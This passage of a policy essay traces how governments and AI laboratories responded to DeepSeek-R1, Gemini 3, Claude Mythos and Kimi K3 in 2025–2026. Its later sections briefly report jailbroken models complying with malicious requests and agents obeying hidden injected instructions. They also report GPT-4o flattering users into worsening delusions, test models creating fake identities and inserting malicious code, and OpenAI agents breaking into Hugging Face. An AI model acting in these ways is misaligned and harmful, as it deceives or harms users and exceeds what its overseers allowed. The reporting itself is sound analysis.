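| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order and orders a review of export controls | Already under way |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate | Already under way |
| 23 January | Trump signs an order on AI dominance | Already under way |
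| 29 January | Senator Josh Hawley introduces a bill to cut AI ties with China | Cites DeepSeek |
| From late January | Agencies and states ban DeepSeek from official devices | Cites DeepSeek |
| 9 April | The government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Already under discussion |
| 16 April | A House committee publishes a report on DeepSeek | Cites DeepSeek |
| 13 May | The Commerce Department withdraws the AI diffusion rule | Contradicts a simple tightening |
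| 14 July | Nvidia announces that it may sell the H20 again | Contradicts a simple tightening |
| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Already under way |
| 30 September | A government centre publishes its tests of DeepSeek's models | Cites DeepSeek |
| 8 December | Trump approves sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Contradicts a simple tightening |
| 18 December | Trump signs a defence act with two bans on DeepSeek | Cites DeepSeek |

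### January and February 2025

Trump first reacted on the evening of 27 January, in a speech to Republican members of Congress in Florida. He said that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries" (Trump, 2025, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*). He also called a cheaper way of building AI "a positive", because American companies could copy it and spend less, and added that nobody really knew whether DeepSeek's claims were true. He announced no measure in response, and his remarks on DeepSeek fill about half a page of the twenty-page transcript.

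In the same speech, well before he mentioned DeepSeek, Trump threatened tariffs on imported chips, along with medicines and steel. He explained the chip tariffs as a way to bring factories back to the United States. The law firm Mintz, in *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda*, nevertheless treated the chip threat as a first sign of how he would react to DeepSeek.

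David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that R1 proved the president right to revoke Biden's order, because China did not burden its companies with such rules. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had in fact recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Trump had also revoked the order a week before the market fell, so DeepSeek gave his administration a new argument for a decision it had already made. The revocation ended the reporting duties of 2023, but because of its timing it is not a clear case of a government dropping safeguards in response to a rival's breakthrough.

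Congress was more alarmed than the president. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere, and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson called China's progress a serious threat. When a reporter asked Trump in February whether DeepSeek endangered national security, he answered "No" and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, had told Meyer that national security officials would be less pleased than people interested in the technology.

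On 29 January Senator Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the first bill. His office presented it as a response to DeepSeek in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). The bill would have prohibited Americans from importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and investing in Chinese AI. The import ban would presumably have covered R1 itself. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would harm American research more than protect it. According to the law firm Covington, the bill had no cosponsors when Hawley introduced it.

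Bans on official devices had much wider support. On 24 January, before the market fell, the Navy had told its members not to use DeepSeek. The rest of the Pentagon, the House of Representatives, NASA and several states, including Texas and New York, followed within weeks. On 6 February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed a ban for all federal employees. They modelled it on the existing TikTok ban (Brown, 2025, *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*). Supporters worried that the app would give the Chinese government access to official data.

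These bans responded to DeepSeek's popularity and had little to do with the race to develop AI. Keeping the app off civil servants' phones may protect the data on them, but it doesn't slow Chinese AI development or speed up American development.

### The H20 licence and the diffusion rule

Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. The chip is about a seventh as fast at calculation as the H100, which Nvidia sold elsewhere, so it is poorly suited to training large models. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and fast memory matters most when a trained model writes long answers, as reasoning models such as R1 do. R1 therefore made the H20 more valuable to Chinese companies and gave American officials more reason to restrict it.

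On 9 April the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and commitments it could no longer use. Officials justified the requirement by saying the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and didn't mention DeepSeek. Bloomberg had reported in January that officials were considering limits on the H20 and that the discussions had begun under Biden. DeepSeek didn't prompt the idea, though it probably made the decision more urgent.

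The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April. The committee's leaders, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, had already asked the White House to consider new controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on. The report accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, altering answers to suit the Communist Party, probably training its models on the outputs of American models without permission, and using tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that American companies could not legally sell to China. The claim about the chips is the most important for export controls and the hardest to check. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 chips of a type that had been legal when Nvidia sold them, and Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work complied with the controls, according to Nolan in *Trump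 calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*.

The committee later described the Chip Security Act as a response to its report's findings on DeepSeek, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after their sale, so that officials could notice if someone had moved them to China.

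On 13 May, four weeks after the committee's report, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the AI diffusion rule. In its last week, Biden's administration had published the rule to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. The rule let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely and capped sales to most other countries. Robert Trager of Oxford University had told Meyer in January that Trump would probably like the rule, because countries that wanted a higher cap would have to bargain with him. Instead, the department called it burdensome and said it would harm relations with dozens of countries.

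The withdrawal did not allow any additional sales to China itself, and on the same day the department warned companies that using AI chips made by Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, could break American rules. But the withdrawal did remove a barrier to smuggling when Congress was accusing DeepSeek of getting its chips that way. If DeepSeek had led the government to keep tightening controls, this rule would have been one of the last it abandoned.

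### The H20 again, the AI Action Plan and the tests of DeepSeek

Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had promised it licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, so Nvidia sold few of them.

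The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, one day after the 180-day deadline. In January Mintz had suggested that DeepSeek might push the administration to finish the plan early. The plan contained more than 90 recommendations, many of them about approving data centres and power plants faster or selling American AI to allies.

DeepSeek may still have influenced the plan, since two of the plan's recommendations are easier to explain after R1 than before it. Trump's advisers wanted the United States to have leading open-weight models, and they told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party propaganda. Companies had also used DeepSeek to argue for policies they wanted. In its March proposals for the plan, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and asked for fewer restrictions on American developers.

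The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran the tests. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June, when Lutnick renamed it and gave it a greater focus on national security and competition. On 30 September, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with several American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than DeepSeek's best. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

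CAISI also found that one of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Both models came out in August 2025, after American companies had had seven months to lower their costs, so this does not show that the surprise in January over DeepSeek's low costs was mistaken. CAISI had a political reason to find fault with DeepSeek, since it had been told in the Action Plan to look for particular faults, but the gap in resistance to misuse is too wide for this motive to explain much of it. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so warnings about DeepSeek had evidently not put many people off.

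### H200 sales and the two bans that became law

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20 and is suitable for training large models, so it would help Chinese companies build better AI software. Ten days later he signed the annual defence act, which barred DeepSeek from military systems. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) called the chip sales a notable exception to a general trend of separating American and Chinese technology.

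None of the separate bills about DeepSeek became law in 2025, but Congress put two bans into the defence act. Section 6604 keeps DeepSeek's app off national security systems in the intelligence agencies. The broader Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. It also covers AI from any company in which High-Flyer owns at least 20%, and it applies to defence contractors when they work on Pentagon contracts. The Secretary of Defense can make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and essential missions.

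The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes Section 1532 as also banning systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general, but the section's text only requires the Secretary to consider excluding AI from companies in those countries.

Lawmakers had proposed much more. By June 2025, the House and Senate both had bills to ban DeepSeek from federal devices, and another proposal would have banned it for federal contractors, according to FedScoop's *Congress seeks ban on government use of foreign adversary AI*. That month Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and two senators introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have barred federal agencies from using any Chinese model. Nellis noted in *US lawmakers introduce bill to bar Chinese AI in US government agencies* that the act followed a Reuters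 report in which a senior American official accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services. Hawley's bill and Gottheimer's were both still in committee in June 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

One part of Hawley's proposal did pass in a milder form. The defence act gave the Treasury clear authority to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and provided $150 million a year for the work. But this continued a programme Biden had started in 2023, so Congress might well have passed it without DeepSeek.

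In 2025, Congress removed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, from the defence act after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* recounted this a year later, when stricter chip bills were close to passing. Banning chip sales costs Nvidia billions of dollars, while banning a foreign app from government computers costs American companies almost nothing. Alarm about DeepSeek was not enough to outweigh Nvidia's potential losses in 2025.

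### How both sides of the export-control debate used R1

Supporters and opponents of export controls each claimed that R1 had proved them right. Opponents thought the controls had failed because a Chinese company had built the kind of advanced AI that the United States had tried to keep China from building. Some even argued that the controls had backfired. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, Malik (2025) suggested that a shortage of chips might have made Chinese researchers more innovative, and the Internet Governance Project thought that controls were making Chinese companies more competitive.

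Supporters replied that DeepSeek had succeeded because the controls were too weak. In a report for the Hudson Institute, *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, Turkel blamed loopholes and poor enforcement, and called for rewards for informants and higher fines. Supporters also pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named access to chips as his company's biggest problem.

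Supporters and opponents of export controls could both cite R1 as proof because neither side could observe what DeepSeek would have built without the controls. A good Chinese model could equally mean that the controls were useless or that they prevented a better one.

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the first export controls of October 2022. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100, and much of DeepSeek's cleverest engineering went into working around this limit. So opponents were probably right that the controls encouraged some innovation, although the need for this work shows that they also hindered DeepSeek. The American government did not restrict the H800 until October 2023, and Roberts, writing for RUSI, noted that DeepSeek had obtained its chips before then. We can therefore learn almost nothing from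 R1 about whether the stricter rules worked.

Bresnick told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's capacity to train AI by only 10 to 15%, and that they might take another year or two to have their full effect. He said the gap would grow as American companies installed newer chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. If the report was correct, that failure is better evidence for the controls than R1 was against them, because DeepSeek was trying to manage without American chips.

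Some critics of the diffusion rule still supported export controls. Turkel wanted stricter enforcement against China but thought the rule would drive friendly countries to buy from Huawei. Yasir Atalan, in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary for the Washington research centre CSIS, also criticised the rule and wanted more targeted controls, but he expected a shortage of chips to keep China from offering its AI services to the whole world. Training a good model takes far fewer chips than serving it to hundreds of millions of people, so export controls could fail to prevent an impressive launch and still limit how many people could use the model afterwards.

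### The "Sputnik moment" from AlphaGo to DeepSeek

People first applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to AI to describe a shock to China. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China more than 2,000 years ago. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). But AlphaGo probably strengthened an effort that had already begun, since two months is very little time to produce a national plan and Chinese scientists had been asking for a large AI programme before either match.

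The American side took up the phrase on 26 January 2025, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Newspapers repeated the comparison all week, but Andreessen was not calling for alarm. He praised DeepSeek for giving R1 away and agreed with Trump that lower costs were good news. His firm invests in AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap models.

By 2026 Chinese state media were objecting to the comparison. *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), published on 13 July by People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, criticised Western analysts for seeing every Chinese achievement as a threat. It preferred the term "DeepSeek Moment", meaning a cheap and openly shared Chinese breakthrough, and traced this generosity to thousands of years of Chinese thought. It also complained about restrictions on chips. The Chinese government has an interest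 in a more peaceful name, since Americans who feel threatened by Chinese AI are more likely to support those restrictions.

### How well the comparison fits

Most critics of the comparison began by noting that Sputnik put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States, whereas R1 at most brought a Chinese company level with OpenAI. Roberts thought R1 had few meaningful parallels with Sputnik, because little suggested that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI. Malik wrote that R1 was no technical advance on existing chatbots and was just as unreliable. He cited tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims 30% of the time and gave no answer 53% of the time. The averages for ten leading chatbots were 40% and 22%. He thought the real change was economic, and that R1 would have caused no panic if it had come from an American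 university.

Atalan added that the Soviets had built Sputnik without American help, while DeepSeek depended on American chips and research. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them immediately, which they could not do with the secret Soviet rocket. Still, he said R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet" and warned that the next Chinese advance could be one.

The best-known defence of the comparison came from the journalist Fareed Zakaria, who argued in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that the episode was in some ways bigger than Sputnik. Few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, but DeepSeek was a private company that had succeeded cheaply in what he considered the most important technology of the future. This is a good reason to take DeepSeek seriously, but it also makes the two events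 less alike.

Zakaria was right that the difference between a government and a private company matters. The Soviet state decided to launch Sputnik, so the launch showed what that state wanted and could do. DeepSeek's success shows much less about the Chinese government's plans. Atalan suspected that the government had coordinated R1's release with those of three other Chinese laboratories just before the Lunar New Year. He gave no evidence beyond the timing, and companies often hurry to finish work before a long holiday.

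Sputnik and DeepSeek-R1 both surprised the public and most politicians far more than the people who had been following the subject, a similarity that most of the critics missed. But Eisenhower kept his reassuring information secret, while anyone who doubted DeepSeek's cost figure could look up what it left out. That may be one reason the alarm faded much faster in 2025.

The military difference is larger, because Sputnik made Americans fear Soviet missiles and R1 posed no comparable danger. Five months later, an unnamed official accused DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military, but its models were available to every army in the world. The missile gap is a closer parallel. American analysts could not count DeepSeek's chips, just as they had been unable to count Soviet missiles, and in both cases the highest estimates suited people who were already asking for a stronger response.

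The two responses differed most in public spending. After Sputnik, Congress sharply raised the National Science Foundation's budget. In January 2025 the analyst Ed Mills expected DeepSeek to lead to more federal investment in AI research, according to Meyer. Instead, Trump proposed cutting the foundation's budget by 56% and that of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, by nearly 40%. In Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, the economist Alex Tabarrok concluded that the United States had responded to Sputnik with ambition and to DeepSeek with "defensiveness and retreat".

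Tabarrok's contrast needs correcting because DeepSeek did not cause the proposed cuts, and Congress largely refused to make them. The cuts were part of a general reduction in federal spending, and Tabarrok acknowledged that some of the changes he criticised had begun earlier. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending bills Congress advanced that month gave the foundation $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before, and slightly increased the institutes' funding. Public research funding therefore stayed roughly level, instead of growing as it had after Sputnik or shrinking as Tabarrok feared.

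By 2025, private companies were already making the kind of investment that the government had made in 1958. Tabarrok noted that the research budgets of large technology companies exceeded $200 billion a year, more than the federal government spent on research. Only a government could pay for a space programme in 1957, so a frightened public had to demand action from Congress. The companies that felt threatened by DeepSeek had their own money and had committed much of it before R1 appeared. They wanted permits, electricity and fewer rules from Washington more than they wanted grants, and Trump had promised them most of that in his first week.

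Roberts thought that China could still cause the kind of sudden shock that the Sputnik comparison implies. American companies had bet almost entirely on larger models and more chips, while the Chinese government was also supporting other approaches, such as AI inspired by the brain. If one of those worked, Chinese developers might overtake the American companies that had neglected it, and having more Nvidia chips would not necessarily help the Americans catch up.

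## Gemini 3, Claude Mythos and Kimi K3: the shocks of late 2025 and 2026

Ten months after the release of DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI had to respond to a rival's breakthrough, as Google had after ChatGPT. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine and other products the same day. The model soon led the ranking on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Thirteen days after the launch, Sam Altman declared a "code red".

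### Why Gemini 3 worried OpenAI

Google said that part of the improvement in Gemini 3 came from pre-training, the broad first stage of training. This surprised many people in the industry, who thought that companies had already got most of what they could from that stage. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) mentions rumours that many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs that year had produced models no better than earlier ones. Altman partly confirmed this in August 2026, when he told Time magazine that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be on pre-training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

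Gemini 3 was a capability surprise that was awkward for OpenAI to respond to. DeepSeek had published how it trained R1, but Google did not publish a method that OpenAI could copy.

OpenAI also risked losing users to Google. The Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November. ChatGPT was still well ahead, with more than 800 million users a week. But OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips, which it could only pay for if its revenue kept growing quickly. That made it harder for OpenAI than for a company with Google's profits to wait and see whether the fall in visits lasted.

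### What OpenAI postponed

Altman announced the code red in a memo on 1 December. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) says he wanted to move resources to ChatGPT and delay other work, including advertising. OpenAI also put off an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), says Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

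The "code red" was less exceptional than the phrase suggests. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company had declared several before to focus everyone on one goal (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Earlier ones concerned DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI mostly reacted to Gemini 3 by moving people and chips between projects, so it was racing to improve ChatGPT but not necessarily moving faster as a company.

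Most of the delays were short. On 16 January 2026, 46 days after the memo, OpenAI announced it was starting to test advertisements (Goldman 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). By early February, ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to an internal message described by Business Today (2026). The new effort on ChatGPT may have helped, but growth after the holidays could have other causes.

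Delaying agents may have been a worse mistake than delaying advertisements. By August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had become a leading tool for developers, and the company's reported annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. An eight-week delay can't explain a gap of that size, but OpenAI had focused on the rival that had just surprised it while Anthropic was taking its business customers. OpenAI later began winding down Sora and other side projects to catch up with Anthropic.

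### Whether OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, denied that the release was a direct response to Gemini 3. She said the company had worked on the model for many months and that the code red had helped with the release but had not determined its date. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that business customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman wrote his memo.

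That shows when OpenAI built the model, but not when it had planned to release it. The Verge reported on 5 December that OpenAI had planned the release for later that month and moved it up because of competition. The Journal's sources also said that executives had overruled employees who asked for more time to improve the model. If these reports are right, Gemini 3 brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward by a few weeks at most. It did not speed up the research, which was already finished or nearly finished.

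The release restored OpenAI's position on many tests. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts on 70.9% of a set of professional tasks, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 38.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied on an independent index of programming ability (*OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*).

### The code red and ChatGPT's safeguards

The employees who asked to postpone GPT-5.2 wanted time to improve it, and the Journal did not report that they had safety concerns. Altman's instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" is more worrying. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and OpenAI can train its models to give the kind of answer that people choose. Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, which are likewise based on people's choices between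 answers.

OpenAI had relied heavily on these choices when it trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024. Prerelease versions scored hardly any better on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but people loved them. Some employees warned that overusing the method could make models unsafe. By spring 2025, GPT-4o had become so eager to agree with users that families accused it of worsening the delusions of people who later killed themselves or lost touch with reality. OpenAI then reduced the influence of user feedback in training. According to the report reprinted by Low, Altman believed in December that the company had dealt with the worst of the problem and could now use the method to get people to use ChatGPT more often.

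So pressure from a rival led OpenAI back to a technique that had harmed some of its users, though there is no public evidence that this made GPT-5.2 worse. OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, the new model was safer than its predecessors on self-harm and emotional dependence. During the code red, the company also postponed the "adult mode" it had promised for December to the first quarter of 2026, because it was still working on how to recognise teenagers without misidentifying adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). OpenAI was evidently willing to rush a model that competed directly with Gemini 3, but it delayed a less urgent product until the safeguard was ready.

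### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview alarmed people because it could find security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic wrote that within a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. Many were critical, and they affected every major operating system. Someone with such a model could use it to break into computers or to fix the flaws before attackers exploited them.

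Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it published a 244-page description of the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had done so for a model that customers could not buy. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws. The programme included $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it could do so safely.

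In 2022, Anthropic kept its first chatbot private and avoided drawing attention to what it could do. In 2026 it announced what Mythos Preview could do but didn't sell it to ordinary customers. Competitors learned how far ahead Anthropic was, but didn't immediately have to fear losing those customers to it. The announcement may therefore have been less likely to start a scramble than the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could use on the day it came out.

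### Caution or speed after Mythos

Officials in Washington treated Mythos Preview as a danger to American companies. On Tuesday 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar future models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and noted that the bankers were already in town (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). That made it easier to meet at short notice, but the head of the central bank does not usually brief bankers on a single new product.

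The Information reported that Altman told employees in June that OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. He also called this the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. OpenAI copied Anthropic's limited release, but at least partly because officials wanted it to.

Mythos does not seem to have slowed competitors' research that spring. After the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was already known for finding vulnerabilities and that OpenAI would soon have stronger models. If other laboratories were that close, Anthropic could give defenders only a limited head start by holding its model back. Anthropic also kept developing models, and by June its Fable model was the most advanced American system on offer.

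Britain contributed mainly by testing the models. Its AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, recorded 19 unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most came from Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests gave officials a reason for caution that did not depend on the companies' own claims about their models.

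Chinese developers continued to publish strong models that anyone could download. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July. These releases show the limit of what Anthropic or the American government could achieve by restricting access to one model, since a Chinese company that built an equally capable model might make it available to everyone. They are little evidence of how Chinese officials privately judged Mythos.

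Mythos Preview led to more caution about who could use the strongest American models, but at first there was no comparable caution about building them. A company gives up much less by restricting access than by stopping research, because it can still sell the model to large customers, use it for its own work, and open it to the public later.

### The claims for Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping opened China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. O'Brien (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* that the timing was probably deliberate. K3 led Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that people see). Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 might be the biggest release of the year and that he expected it to do as well in other rankings.

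K3's price was less startling than DeepSeek-R1's had been. R1 had cost less than a twentieth as much to use as o1, while K3 cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and was the most expensive Chinese model so far. K3 was surprising mainly for its capability, and its open weights made it more threatening to companies that sell access to closed models.

Outsiders also could not tell how Moonshot had done it. The company, a partner of Huawei, did not say which chips it had used. In February Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using distillation to copy Claude's abilities without permission. The Chinese government called such accusations groundless. If distillation explained much of K3's success, the model would be evidence of how quickly a follower can copy, but much weaker evidence of whether it could take the lead. American companies had also borrowed from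 Moonshot. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had built one of its main products on Moonshot's earlier K2.5 model.

### How far behind Chinese developers were

Technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to K3 an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one after DeepSeek-R1. He thought K3 could be good for parts of the AI industry but threaten the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. These opinions are compatible because a model that is nearly as good and much cheaper can take customers from a company even if the model's developer hasn't caught up in research.

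Estimates of the American lead varied widely. On 22 July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut it from months to weeks. He disclosed that Alibaba owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post. By about the start of December, an article carried by Hindustan Times put Chinese developers around six months behind and said this had been the case for some time. If the later estimate is right, the lead had not shrunk to weeks in July, or had done so only on some tasks.

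The difference is partly because people compared different things. A ranking for front-end coding measures one skill and partly reflects which designs people find attractive. The six-month figure is a rough judgement about Chinese developers in general. Neither carefully measures K3 across many kinds of work.

Restraint by American companies may also have made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. OpenAI had begun with a limited release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public. Most people could compare K3 only with the models they could use. A laboratory that delays a release for safety therefore hurts its reputation, because a rival can appear to have overtaken it while the laboratory's best model is still in private testing.

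### The debate in Washington

According to Chow, K3 left American policymakers to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. Tighter access would make distillation and misuse harder, but it would also encourage foreign customers to choose a Chinese model they could download and keep. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

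By December the Commerce Department had issued rules that made it much harder for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Congress was considering several bills for stricter controls, and on 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track its chips. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that remote access provided nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI, and smuggled chips another fifth.

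The article in Hindustan Times traces the renewed push for these measures to a controversy at Nvidia rather than to K3. K3 may have made lawmakers more receptive, as R1 had probably made the H20 licence more urgent in 2025. The rules could slow Moonshot considerably. Alibaba and Tencent have stockpiled chips and earn profits from other businesses, while Moonshot loses money and must keep releasing new models to attract investors, so it could run out of money if it falls behind.

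### K3 and the call for deliberate pacing

Within two weeks of K3's release, more than 1,100 people who worked in AI had called for deliberate pacing of the most advanced research. K3 gave their opponents an obvious argument. If the American lead was only a few weeks, even a short pause by American companies could put China ahead, and Moonshot had not promised to pause too.

The shock evidently did not stop people from signing, but it may have discouraged others, and we can't know how many would have signed if Moonshot had released K3 a month later. The letter also may not have been a reaction to K3, since its organisers may have been preparing it before 16 July. Most signatories did not decide when their employers released a model, so their support is weaker evidence of restraint than a change in a company's plans would be.

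But companies did change their plans. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that leading laboratories seemed to have paused at the frontier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both held models back. He traced the caution to Mythos and to later cases in which AI models broke into real computer systems. By then the White House was also planning to examine the most capable models before their general release. A Chinese company had apparently come within weeks of the lead a month earlier, and the step-by-step model predicts that the former leader would speed up in response.

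In July, the laboratories had also learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, during a test. A source told Axios that the incident started a broader change in how laboratories thought about developing stronger models safely. Dan Shipper, the head of the technology company Every, said that researchers inside the laboratories were worried because the problem appeared more widespread than they had first believed. K3 had shown the laboratories that a competitor was close, but they would have had this problem with their own systems even without one.

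Siegler also lists less flattering explanations. Companies preparing to go public might want to control their spending, have run out of computing capacity, or hope that new rules would keep out smaller competitors. Any of these could make a pause attractive to a company that was not especially worried about safety. They also make it harder to tell how much pressure K3 exerted, because a company short of chips may be unable to speed up even if it wants to.

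## Capability, adoption or cost: which news sets off a race

Google rushed out a chatbot after ChatGPT, but the leading American laboratories held models back a month after Kimi K3. This difference may be partly due to what people learned from each event. A capability surprise changes beliefs about what a rival's system can do. An adoption surprise changes beliefs about how many people will use a system whose abilities were largely known, and a cost surprise changes beliefs about how cheaply a rival can reach a known level of ability. One launch can cause all three kinds of surprise, and it can surprise investors and engineers in different ways.

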